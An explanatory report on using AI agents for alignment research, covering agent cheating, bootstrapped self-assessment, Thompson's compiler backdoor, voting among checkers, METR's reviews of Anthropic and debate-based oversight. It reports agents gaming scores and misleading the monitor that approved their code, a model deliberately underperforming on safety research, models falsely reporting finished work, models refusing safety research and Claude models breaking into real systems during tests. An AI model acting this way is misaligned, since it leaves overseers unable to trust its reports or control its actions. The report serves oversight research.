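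The result is impressive for so little work, but 65% is not nine-tenths of the full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The early model had also had some training on alignment-related data. Sonnet 5 is only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 on the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, scoring 156 to Opus 4.8's 158. The team did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

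### How the agents cheated

In the weak-to-strong study, the agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others ran code to see whether it worked instead of learning to judge it, retrained with many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score highest, or worked out some correct answers from the scores the server sent back. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found more. The team disqualified the entries it caught using them and advises others to test agents' ideas on entirely new data.

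Chen and colleagues looked for cheating more systematically. After the runs, a Claude monitor scored each section of all 1,601 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, for suspicious behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then read every flagged transcript in full and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4% of all transcripts. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In ten it had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code (some did more than one). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the paper reports none of their methods.

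The 2.4% counts only the cheating the monitor found. Agents often revealed their cheating by writing down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues say these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A model that kept such thoughts out of its written reasoning could cheat more often and still have a lower measured rate.

All of this cheating aimed at a higher score, but a scheming agent might instead do poor safety research on purpose. AISI looked for this in four models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. In April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reported no confirmed sabotage of safety research, though some of the models often refused to do the research. By November, according to frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, OpenAI had caught its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research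 tasks. A good automatic score limits the damage from this sabotage. If an agent hands in a deliberately weak method, the method scores low and nobody uses it, so only time is lost. Without such a score, people might not notice that the work was bad.

### Research without a ready-made score

Researchers spend much of their day deciding what to try next, and there is no automatic way to score those decisions. Anthropic tried to measure this judgement by comparing models' proposed next steps with the researcher's at 129 points where the researcher took a wrong turn. A Claude judge preferred the best model's step in 64% of cases.

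The moments came from real working sessions between January and March 2026. Anthropic says that picking only wrong turns makes the test unfair as a comparison between people and models. The Claude model that judged the answers could also see how the session had ended, so it had evidence that the human's idea had failed but none about the model's idea, which nobody had tried.

At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the model won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, the researcher would have to take a wrong turn in about 68% of all decisions for the model to win half of them, which seems like a lot even for research. The rise in the win rate on wrong turns, from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, is more informative because every model faced the same moments. It suggests that models are getting better at seeing how to recover from a wrong turn.

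*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) is closer to everyday safety work. It tests AI agents on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Ten agents were given a tool that breaks a small model's internal activity down into 131,072 features. For each of 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese, the agent had to run experiments and find the feature that best represented it. The best agent, running on the Chinese model Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features that experts had selected. Agents came close to the experts at finding a feature that responds to the concept and not to lookalikes, with a top score of 92.9 against 98.9. They did much worse at finding a feature that makes the model produce the concept when turned up, with a top score of 31.5 against 57.8. Agents often designed sensible experiments but misread the measurements. This could be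 a serious weakness in safety work, because a feature that merely accompanies deception, for instance, would be a poor means of controlling it.

These tests are narrow. In a LessWrong forum post in late November 2026, Frmsaul found benchmarks for particular kinds of safety research but no large, general one.

Agents did badly when researchers took the score away. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had outscored the 28 safety researchers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions and firmly rejected both.

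The agents did all the engineering without help, and their early ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested them on small, hand-made or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and presented weak negative results as findings. They received AI reviews that identified many of the problems human reviewers later raised, but responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the research. They finished with more than half of their running budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

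Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, which may well do better. Even so, Opus 4.8 could improve a method 150 times over when it had a score to measure its progress, but it could not judge for itself when it had properly answered a question.

People supplied that number in both Anthropic studies. They chose the failures, inspected the benchmarks by hand, hid some of the data and thought of most of the side effects to check for. Where people have done this well, agents can now make rapid progress on alignment for a few dollars an hour. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in such research is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations. Agents have begun to do some of the design too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an agent that builds a whole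 benchmark, from the tasks to the grading rules. People can tell the agent what to measure and how, in varying detail, or give it only general rules and let it decide both.

### From measurable problems to the rest

Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because they think success there could help with problems that have no good score. For example, people can grade how well a research project is designed, but not very reliably. If agents discovered a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train a strong model on these grades, treating them as a weak teacher's labels. The model might then grade projects better than the people whose grades it learned from, and its grades would give research agents a score to optimize.

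This depends on the method working in settings very different from the one where the agents found it. So far, their best method has kept about half its strength on code, and another has had no clear effect on a production model. The strong model must also already be good at judging whether research is sound, since these methods mostly draw out knowledge a model has and add little that is new.

Human mistakes about research may also differ from a small model's mistakes about chatbot replies. A student model trained on the small model's labels can recognise many of its errors. But if people consistently overrate some kind of elegant but misleading experiment, a model that learned from their writing may overrate it too, and so fail to recognise their labels as wrong.

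Finally, calculating a PGR requires correct labels, both to find the ceiling and to mark the student's answers. Wen and colleagues had them because people had already recorded which chatbot replies they preferred. Nobody has a reliable list of which research projects are well designed. Developers could apply the method to judging research projects, but they couldn't calculate a PGR to check whether it had worked.

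## When can a system's evidence about its own safety be trusted?

When people have no independent way to check whether an AI system is safe, they have to rely partly on evidence that AI systems produce, sometimes about themselves. *Reliabilism Leveled* (Vogel 2000) describes a simpler case that philosophers have argued over since. A driver called Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge, although she has never tested it. She sees the needle at full and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge reads full and the tank is full, so the gauge was right this time. She does this every day for a month, with the needle at all levels, and never looks in the tank. After thirty successes and no failures, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

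Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and it is puzzling because each step looks acceptable on its own. Vogel used the example to criticise reliabilism, the theory that a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. On this theory, if the gauge works, Roxanne knows that the tank is full. She can also see what the gauge reads, and surely she can combine the two facts and generalise from thirty cases. So she should know that her gauge is reliable, but hardly anyone thinks she does.

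Stewart Cohen (2002), in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, found the same problem in any theory that lets people learn from a source before they know it is reliable. In his example, a father is about to buy a table that looks red, and his son worries that it might be white under red light. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it can't be white under red light.

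A common diagnosis is that these tests could not have failed. Michael Titelbaum (2010) calls them "no-lose" investigations. In terms of probability, a result supports the idea that the gauge works only if the result is more likely with a working gauge than with a broken one:

strength of evidence = P(result | gauge works) ÷ P(result | gauge is broken)

A gauge always agrees with itself, whether or not it works, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and thirty results don't change Roxanne's odds. She would learn more by comparing the gauge with the petrol pump. Suppose a working gauge would agree with the pump 95% of the time and a broken one 20% of the time. Each separate agreement then multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 4.75. If she started at even odds, three agreements would raise the probability that it works to about 99%.

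Philosophers disagree about what general rule to draw from this. One possible rule is that nobody can learn from a source without first knowing that it is reliable. This would block Roxanne's reasoning, but it also threatens knowledge from eyesight and memory, since people can test these only by using them again. Cohen suggested that people come to know particular facts and the reliability of their senses together, once enough of their beliefs support one another. James Van Cleve (2003) accepted some circular reasoning because he thought knowledge was impossible without it. Michael Bergmann (2004) held that circular support can be harmless for someone with no reason to doubt the source, but cannot remove a doubt that someone already has.

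Even the more permissive of these answers helps little with AI. A developer assesses a new model because there is serious doubt about it, and the developer usually has another way to investigate, just as Roxanne can use the pump.

Evidence from a suspect source can still be useful when it's bad news. If the gauge reads full after a 300-kilometre drive, Roxanne can tell that it's broken without opening the tank. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned Claude models. Approval from Claude would be weak evidence, because a well-aligned model and a misaligned model that wanted to be deployed would both approve. But if Claude says a figure is wrong, people can check the figure without having to trust Claude.

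### A flaw that survives inspection

Programmers met a harder version of this problem in 1984, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He showed how to hide a flaw in a compiler without leaving any trace in its source code, the text that programmers write. It takes four steps:

1. Add a few lines to the compiler's source code that recognise the computer's login program and slip a secret password into it during compiling. Anyone who reads the login program's source code will find nothing wrong, but anyone who reads the compiler's will see the trick.
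2. Add some more lines that recognise the source code of the compiler itself, and put both tricks into the new compiler.
3. Compile all this once, to get a corrupted compiler.
4. Delete the added lines from the source code.

The source code is now clean, so even a careful reader would find no problem in it. But the compiler used to compile it is corrupted and puts both tricks back. Every later version inherits the flaw, even if everything is recompiled from scratch.

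David A. Wheeler worked out a remedy in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). The investigator compiles the suspect compiler's clean source code with a second compiler, made independently by other people. The resulting program does what the source code specifies, but its machine instructions differ from the suspect's because the two compilers translate code differently. The investigator then uses this new program to compile the same source code and compares the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

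If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the two must match, because both came from the same source code and the programs that compiled them follow the same rules. If it contains Thompson's tricks, it also contains instructions that the source code does not account for, and the comparison reveals them. This works only if compiling the same code twice always gives the same output. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC, and in his 2009 dissertation he also used it to expose a compiler with a deliberate flaw.

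The independent compiler can be slow and produce clumsy code, because its independence matters more here than its quality. It could even have a secret flaw of its own, as long as that flaw doesn't affect this test in the same way. A match shows only that the machine instructions correspond to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source code and judge whether it is safe.

AI developers can borrow the general idea by asking another company's model to repeat an analysis, but the proof doesn't carry over. No readable source code determines how a trained model will behave, and two honest models will often give different answers, so a disagreement shows people where to investigate but not whether either model is dishonest. Agreement is also less reassuring than it was for Wheeler, because rival companies train their models by similar methods and on much of the same text.

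### How unreliable checkers can make a reliable one

People rarely have a perfect checker, so it matters whether several imperfect ones can replace it. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). One of his methods was to run copies of the same calculation and take a majority vote at each stage.

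Suppose three checkers each judge whether a piece of research is sound, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are. If their errors are independent, the probability is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

Three checkers who are each wrong 10% of the time are therefore wrong together only 2.8% of the time.

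Now suppose that half of each checker's error comes from one shared cause, such as a misleading textbook that all three have read. In 5% of cases this cause makes all three wrong at once. Each checker must still be wrong 10% of the time overall. So if *q* is the chance that a checker goes wrong for some reason of its own in the remaining 95% of cases:

0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.0526

The majority is wrong whenever the shared cause is present, and otherwise when at least two checkers fail separately:

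0.05 + 0.95 × (3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³) ≈ 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080 ≈ 0.058

The error rate is about 5.8%, twice as high as before, although each checker is exactly as good. Adding more checkers makes the contrast sharper:

| Number of checkers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of each error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

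Neither adding checkers nor using a stricter rule can bring the last column below 5%. If all three checkers must approve a system, an unsafe one will pass 0.1% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 5% of the time with the shared cause. The stricter rule would also reject more safe systems. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of safe systems, and does so independently, the three together would reject 27% of them.

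Voting can also increase the error rate. If each checker is wrong 60% of the time, as may happen on a question where nearly everyone has the same misconception, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time even when their errors are otherwise independent.

Von Neumann also allowed for failures in the component that takes the vote. If it reports the wrong result 5% of the time, the three independent checkers' error rate rises from 2.8% to about 7.5%, which removes most of the benefit. He showed that repeated voting in threes can't keep errors under control if this component fails more than one time in six. In AI safety, the person or system that decides what all the evidence adds up to has the same role as this component and can also fail.

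### Errors that nobody intended

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors in AI-run alignment research will be hard to notice and far from independent. Following Leike, they place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria.

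Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. It's hard to define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, for example, but people easily recognise one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on very little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, so a vote among them in 1880 would not have corrected the error. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

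Alignment research involves more of these tasks than capabilities research, where a benchmark score is often enough to tell whether a method worked. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would, so they measure something else, such as its answers on an honesty test, signals inside it, or the behaviour of a weaker model. They then have to judge how well those results predict what the powerful model would do. Combining many such results into an overall safety assessment takes more judgement of the same kind.

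Other sciences recover from many mistakes because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, a developer who relies on an overconfident assessment may discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

These problems can arise even if the AI is not scheming. An agent that learned from flawed human judgements will repeat the flaws because its training rewarded them. Deliberate sabotage would make errors harder to find, because the agent could put them where it expected nobody to look.

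Current models make many mistakes on difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, and tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Researchers could catch these cases easily because they knew in advance that no honest solution existed, but they won't know that about most research questions.

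Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than human ones:

- Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of. Imagine that an agent's papers contain 100 errors and reviewers can spot 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the papers are much better than before, but every remaining error is one that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", and so give away the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Models can also work out who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so the leak could be one that no human reviewer would check for.
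- Copies of one model have the same internal numbers and learned from the same data, so they tend to go wrong together. Agents that learned from the same automatic scorer also pick up its biases.
- Agents can produce far more research than people. Reviewers then have less time for each paper, and a larger body of papers has more room for hidden connections between them.
- Some solutions for very capable AI may depend on arguments that people cannot follow, in which case no reviewer could find the error.

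These reasons are not equally solid. Copies of a model certainly share their weights and training, but nobody knows how much good alignment research will turn out to be beyond human understanding. Unfamiliar mistakes could also be useful. If AI systems tend to make different mistakes from people, a mixed team could be more reliable than either alone. For that to work, people would have to reach their own answer before comparing it with the AI's. A reviewer who only checks the AI's argument for familiar kinds of mistake may well be persuaded by it.

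### Ten papers and one assumption

Research can lead to a wrong conclusion even if it contains no errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI system is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and nobody has noticed how much the evidence depends on it.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose people start out thinking that the system is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if it is not scheming. Ten independent papers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose that, even after reading all ten, people ought to give a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The probability of scheming is then:

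0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

The true risk is about 10%, a hundred times the estimate. Ninety more papers with the same assumption would hardly change that figure, but one good test of the theory might change it greatly.

Assessors could discount papers that obviously depend on each other, such as two that use the same technique to look inside a model, but other connections are much harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. For example, if you toss two fair coins, knowing the first result, the second result, or whether the coins match doesn't help you predict either of the other two facts. But if you know any two of these facts, you can work out the third. Assessors who compared papers only two at a time would miss this kind of connection.

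The connections can also change suddenly. Many studies may assume that models don't practise gradient hacking, which means behaving during training so as to control how it changes them. If the next model learned to do this, all those studies would stop being good evidence at once.

As a partial remedy, engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each claim depends on others. Drawing one forces them to state the connections they know about, but it will leave out any connections nobody has thought of. An agent could instead pick a few key papers for people to study closely. That makes the connections simpler, but people then have to trust the agent's choice.

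Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense the findings of a large body of research into a few new papers. A separate agent would read only these papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the score. The new papers would be short enough for people to read carefully, and a good score would show that they were faithful to the original research, including its mistakes.

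### How people might catch the errors

Human research has the same faults. Alignment is a small field in which people read the same papers and share many assumptions, and human reviewers miss things too. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and claim only that AI research is likely to be worse in this respect. They may be wrong about the total number of errors, since in the example of the 100 errors, training left the papers with a fifth as many. But training also made the reviewers' approval less informative. A human author who is careless about things reviewers can see is often careless about the rest, so a clean-looking paper is some evidence of a sound one. Training an agent on reviewers' approval makes that evidence weaker.

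Carlsmith is more hopeful, because people can judge much alignment research, like ordinary science, by its testable predictions. Suppose an agent claims to know why a model flatters its users, and predicts that removing one kind of training data will halve the flattery while removing another will change nothing. People can run both experiments. Unlike Roxanne's test, the prediction could easily fail, and the result doesn't depend on whether the agent is trustworthy or its argument sounds convincing.

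This is a good answer for individual studies, and probably the best reason to expect useful work from AI researchers soon. It helps less with the overall assessment. People can run experiments only on models that are safe enough for it, so far mostly models weaker than people. All ten papers in the example could make successful predictions about such models and still share an assumption that fails for a stronger one. Carlsmith also notes that difficulty evaluating AI research would slow the automation of capabilities work. That might allow some more time, though he expects capabilities work to be easier to evaluate.

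Another way to catch errors is to test agents on finished research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a project that ended too recently to be in its training data, then comparing its progress from there with that of the original researchers. They also suggest tasks that an expert can judge but a beginner can't. A beginner would assess the work with AI help, and the expert's verdict would show whether the help had improved the beginner's judgement. In a third exercise, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would use its own agents to try to find them.

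Such tests measure how often an agent goes wrong, but it takes many of them to show that the error rate is low. An agent that goes wrong on 6% of projects would still complete 50 of them without a mistake about one time in 20. Finished projects are also a biased sample, because they include only questions that people answered and became confident they had answered correctly. An agent could do well on all of them and badly on questions that nobody has been able to answer. Still, an agent that failed these tests would clearly not be ready for the harder questions, and developers could learn that early and cheaply.

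Bowkis and colleagues also want agents tested on combining evidence, by having them forecast sets of connected events. Someone who forecasts ten elections in one country, for instance, has to allow for the possibility that the polls are wrong in the same direction in all ten. This would measure the skill needed in the ten-paper example, on questions whose answers people will eventually know.

### Outside checks on Anthropic

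A developer can also bring in people from outside. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across this set in August while gathering material to send to METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

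METR itself had not yet found anything. Preparing for an outsider led people to go through the records in a different way, and that was enough to uncover incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that catches only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. All four also came from tests by the same outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch a quite different kind of incident.

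METR had a more ambitious argument to check in Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. There, Anthropic makes eight main claims to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that the company doesn't know about. The evidence comes from earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the way the company trained the new models, and its tests of them. On any one of these grounds alone, Anthropic rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

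We can reasonably be more confident in the whole case than in any of its parts, provided the parts don't fail together, but here some of them could. If Anthropic's tests can't detect a certain kind of misalignment, they would have missed it in the earlier models as well as the new ones. Anthropic does acknowledge, as a limitation of its case, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

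That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they believed this mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't carry out a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims are, so this argument doesn't settle the hardest question, which is what those aims are.

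On that question, Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is a milder version of the problem with Roxanne's test, because if a dangerous model would have produced much the same report, the report is weak evidence that the model is safe. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

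METR had reached a similar verdict twice before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and question framing. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field of research.

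In both cases, the outside evidence served a purpose that the company's evidence could not. But some of it became available only after the model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it.

METR's independence depends partly on what it can see. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the process. Still, the reviewers were judging evidence that Anthropic had gathered and chosen, so they were likely to miss anything the company had overlooked.

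Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), a pseudonymous critic, had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company for the job, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Some of this argument is guesswork, but METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees.

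METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not stopped it from saying unwelcome things. A subtler danger is that people in the same circles share assumptions and fail to question them. Evaluators from different backgrounds would help, and Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

More evaluators would still need definite claims to evaluate. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could show to be true or false, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's stated balance against its bank statement, but METR has mostly had to judge whether an argument is good enough, which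 is the kind of fuzzy task that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

The argument from limited capabilities is easier to check, but it gets weaker with each new model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the company's models, as of July 15, posed a low catastrophic risk. This time it added that those models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Developers who want AI to take over alignment research are trying to build models well beyond that threshold, so they won't be able to argue for long that their models are too weak to be dangerous.

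## How well can AI help people oversee stronger AI?

Scalable oversight, which helps people judge AI systems' work, relies on the assumption that judging or criticising an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that the AI models they tested solved 60–74% of hard programming and logic problems but correctly judged 76–91% of proposed solutions. A model that approved every solution would have been right about 60–74% of the time, so the models had some skill at spotting wrong answers.

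The assumption that checking work is easier than doing it is weaker when there is no quick test. A judge can reject an answer after finding one flaw, but must rule out every serious flaw before accepting it. Confirming that a large program has no security holes can take longer than writing it, especially if the author hid one. Judging is also hard when the judges share a misconception, because a correct answer will look wrong to them.

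### Three ways to help a judge

Suppose a council wants to let heavier lorries use an old steel bridge. An AI writes a 200-page report concluding that the bridge is strong enough. The official who has to decide is not an engineer. On page 140, the report uses the strength of modern steel, but the bridge is made of an older, weaker kind.

**Critiques.** The official gives the report to a second AI and asks it to find the most serious flaw. The second AI points to page 140. The official looks up the type of steel in the construction records and rejects the report. The critique lets the official easily confirm a mistake they could never have found alone.

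The critic might also miss the mistake or invent others. Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether greater ability helps the critic more than the model it is checking.

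In **debate**, one AI defends the report and another attacks it, and each earns a reward for convincing the official. If the attacker says the mistake is in the second half and the defender disagrees, they argue about that half, then about a quarter of the report, and so on. Eight halvings reduce 200 pages to one, and the official has to settle only the question about steel. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

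This works best if the report's conclusion depends on a step that is clearly wrong. But the report could instead be slightly too optimistic in a hundred places, each of them defensible. An honest attacker might then know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to any one decisive error. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and some have designed more elaborate forms of debate to deal with it.

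The official **splits the task** into smaller questions, such as how heavy the lorries are, what steel the builders used and how much of it has rusted away. Separate AIs answer these, splitting any that are still too hard, until each piece is simple enough for a person to check. The official then combines the answers. This exposes the mistake about the steel because an AI has to answer that question separately.

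Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with using this method for safety assessments. Some pieces, such as how fast the rust will spread, will still need judgement. Splitting helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. The answers may also depend on each other. If the estimates for the beams and the joints come from one careless inspection, both could be too high, and the official will overestimate the bridge's strength by treating them as separate evidence. Existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine uncertain answers that are connected like this.

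### What happened when people and weaker models judged

In the first experiments with human judges, in 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Later experiments had better results when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Some of that improvement probably came from the quotations, since judges who can read the text gain less from debate.

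*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment. Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people as judges, hid nothing from them, and divided them among five conditions. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners, then read AI-written arguments and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the people in each condition to start with a false belief about the topic.

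The share of people choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share did not clearly change when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

This is encouraging, but the debate group started below the 50% that people would get by guessing, so a debate that confused everyone would have raised its score to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The evidence from groups of judges is firmer. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though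 only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views on claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The better judges already knew most of the answers, so the study was a weak test of whether debate can help a judge go beyond its own knowledge.

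Elasky and colleagues gave AI judges harder material: 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In each of five pairs of models, a stronger model proposed a solution and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. Sometimes the stronger model only argued for its solution, and sometimes it also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree.

The critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic had no measurable effect in the other two pairs.

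In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better, so it had little to add. The judges in those two pairs also became less careful. In a sample of one judge's correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said. A council official could easily make the same mistake and treat the second AI's opinion as a finding.

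Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could run both checks before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument did not change the verdicts, so one independent critique, which takes less work than a full debate, may be enough when the aim is just to judge an answer.

### Training against a judge

Oversight is harder when a model is learning from a judge's verdicts, because training rewards whatever persuades the judge, including tricks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested whether debate could keep a model from learning such tricks. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

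When the model was rewarded for the judge's approval alone, approval kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap, but the gain was only about two percentage points. The stability matters more than the gain because, on a problem with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

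The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think this sort of manipulation is probably the default unless developers restrict the players. But a short limit also restricts honest critics, who can easily point out in 150 words that page 140 assumes the wrong steel but may not have room to explain a subtle objection to the whole method of calculation.

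### Learning past the teacher's mistakes

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong supervision in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. This approach relies on the stronger student model to overcome the weaker judge's mistakes, rather than helping the judge. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older.

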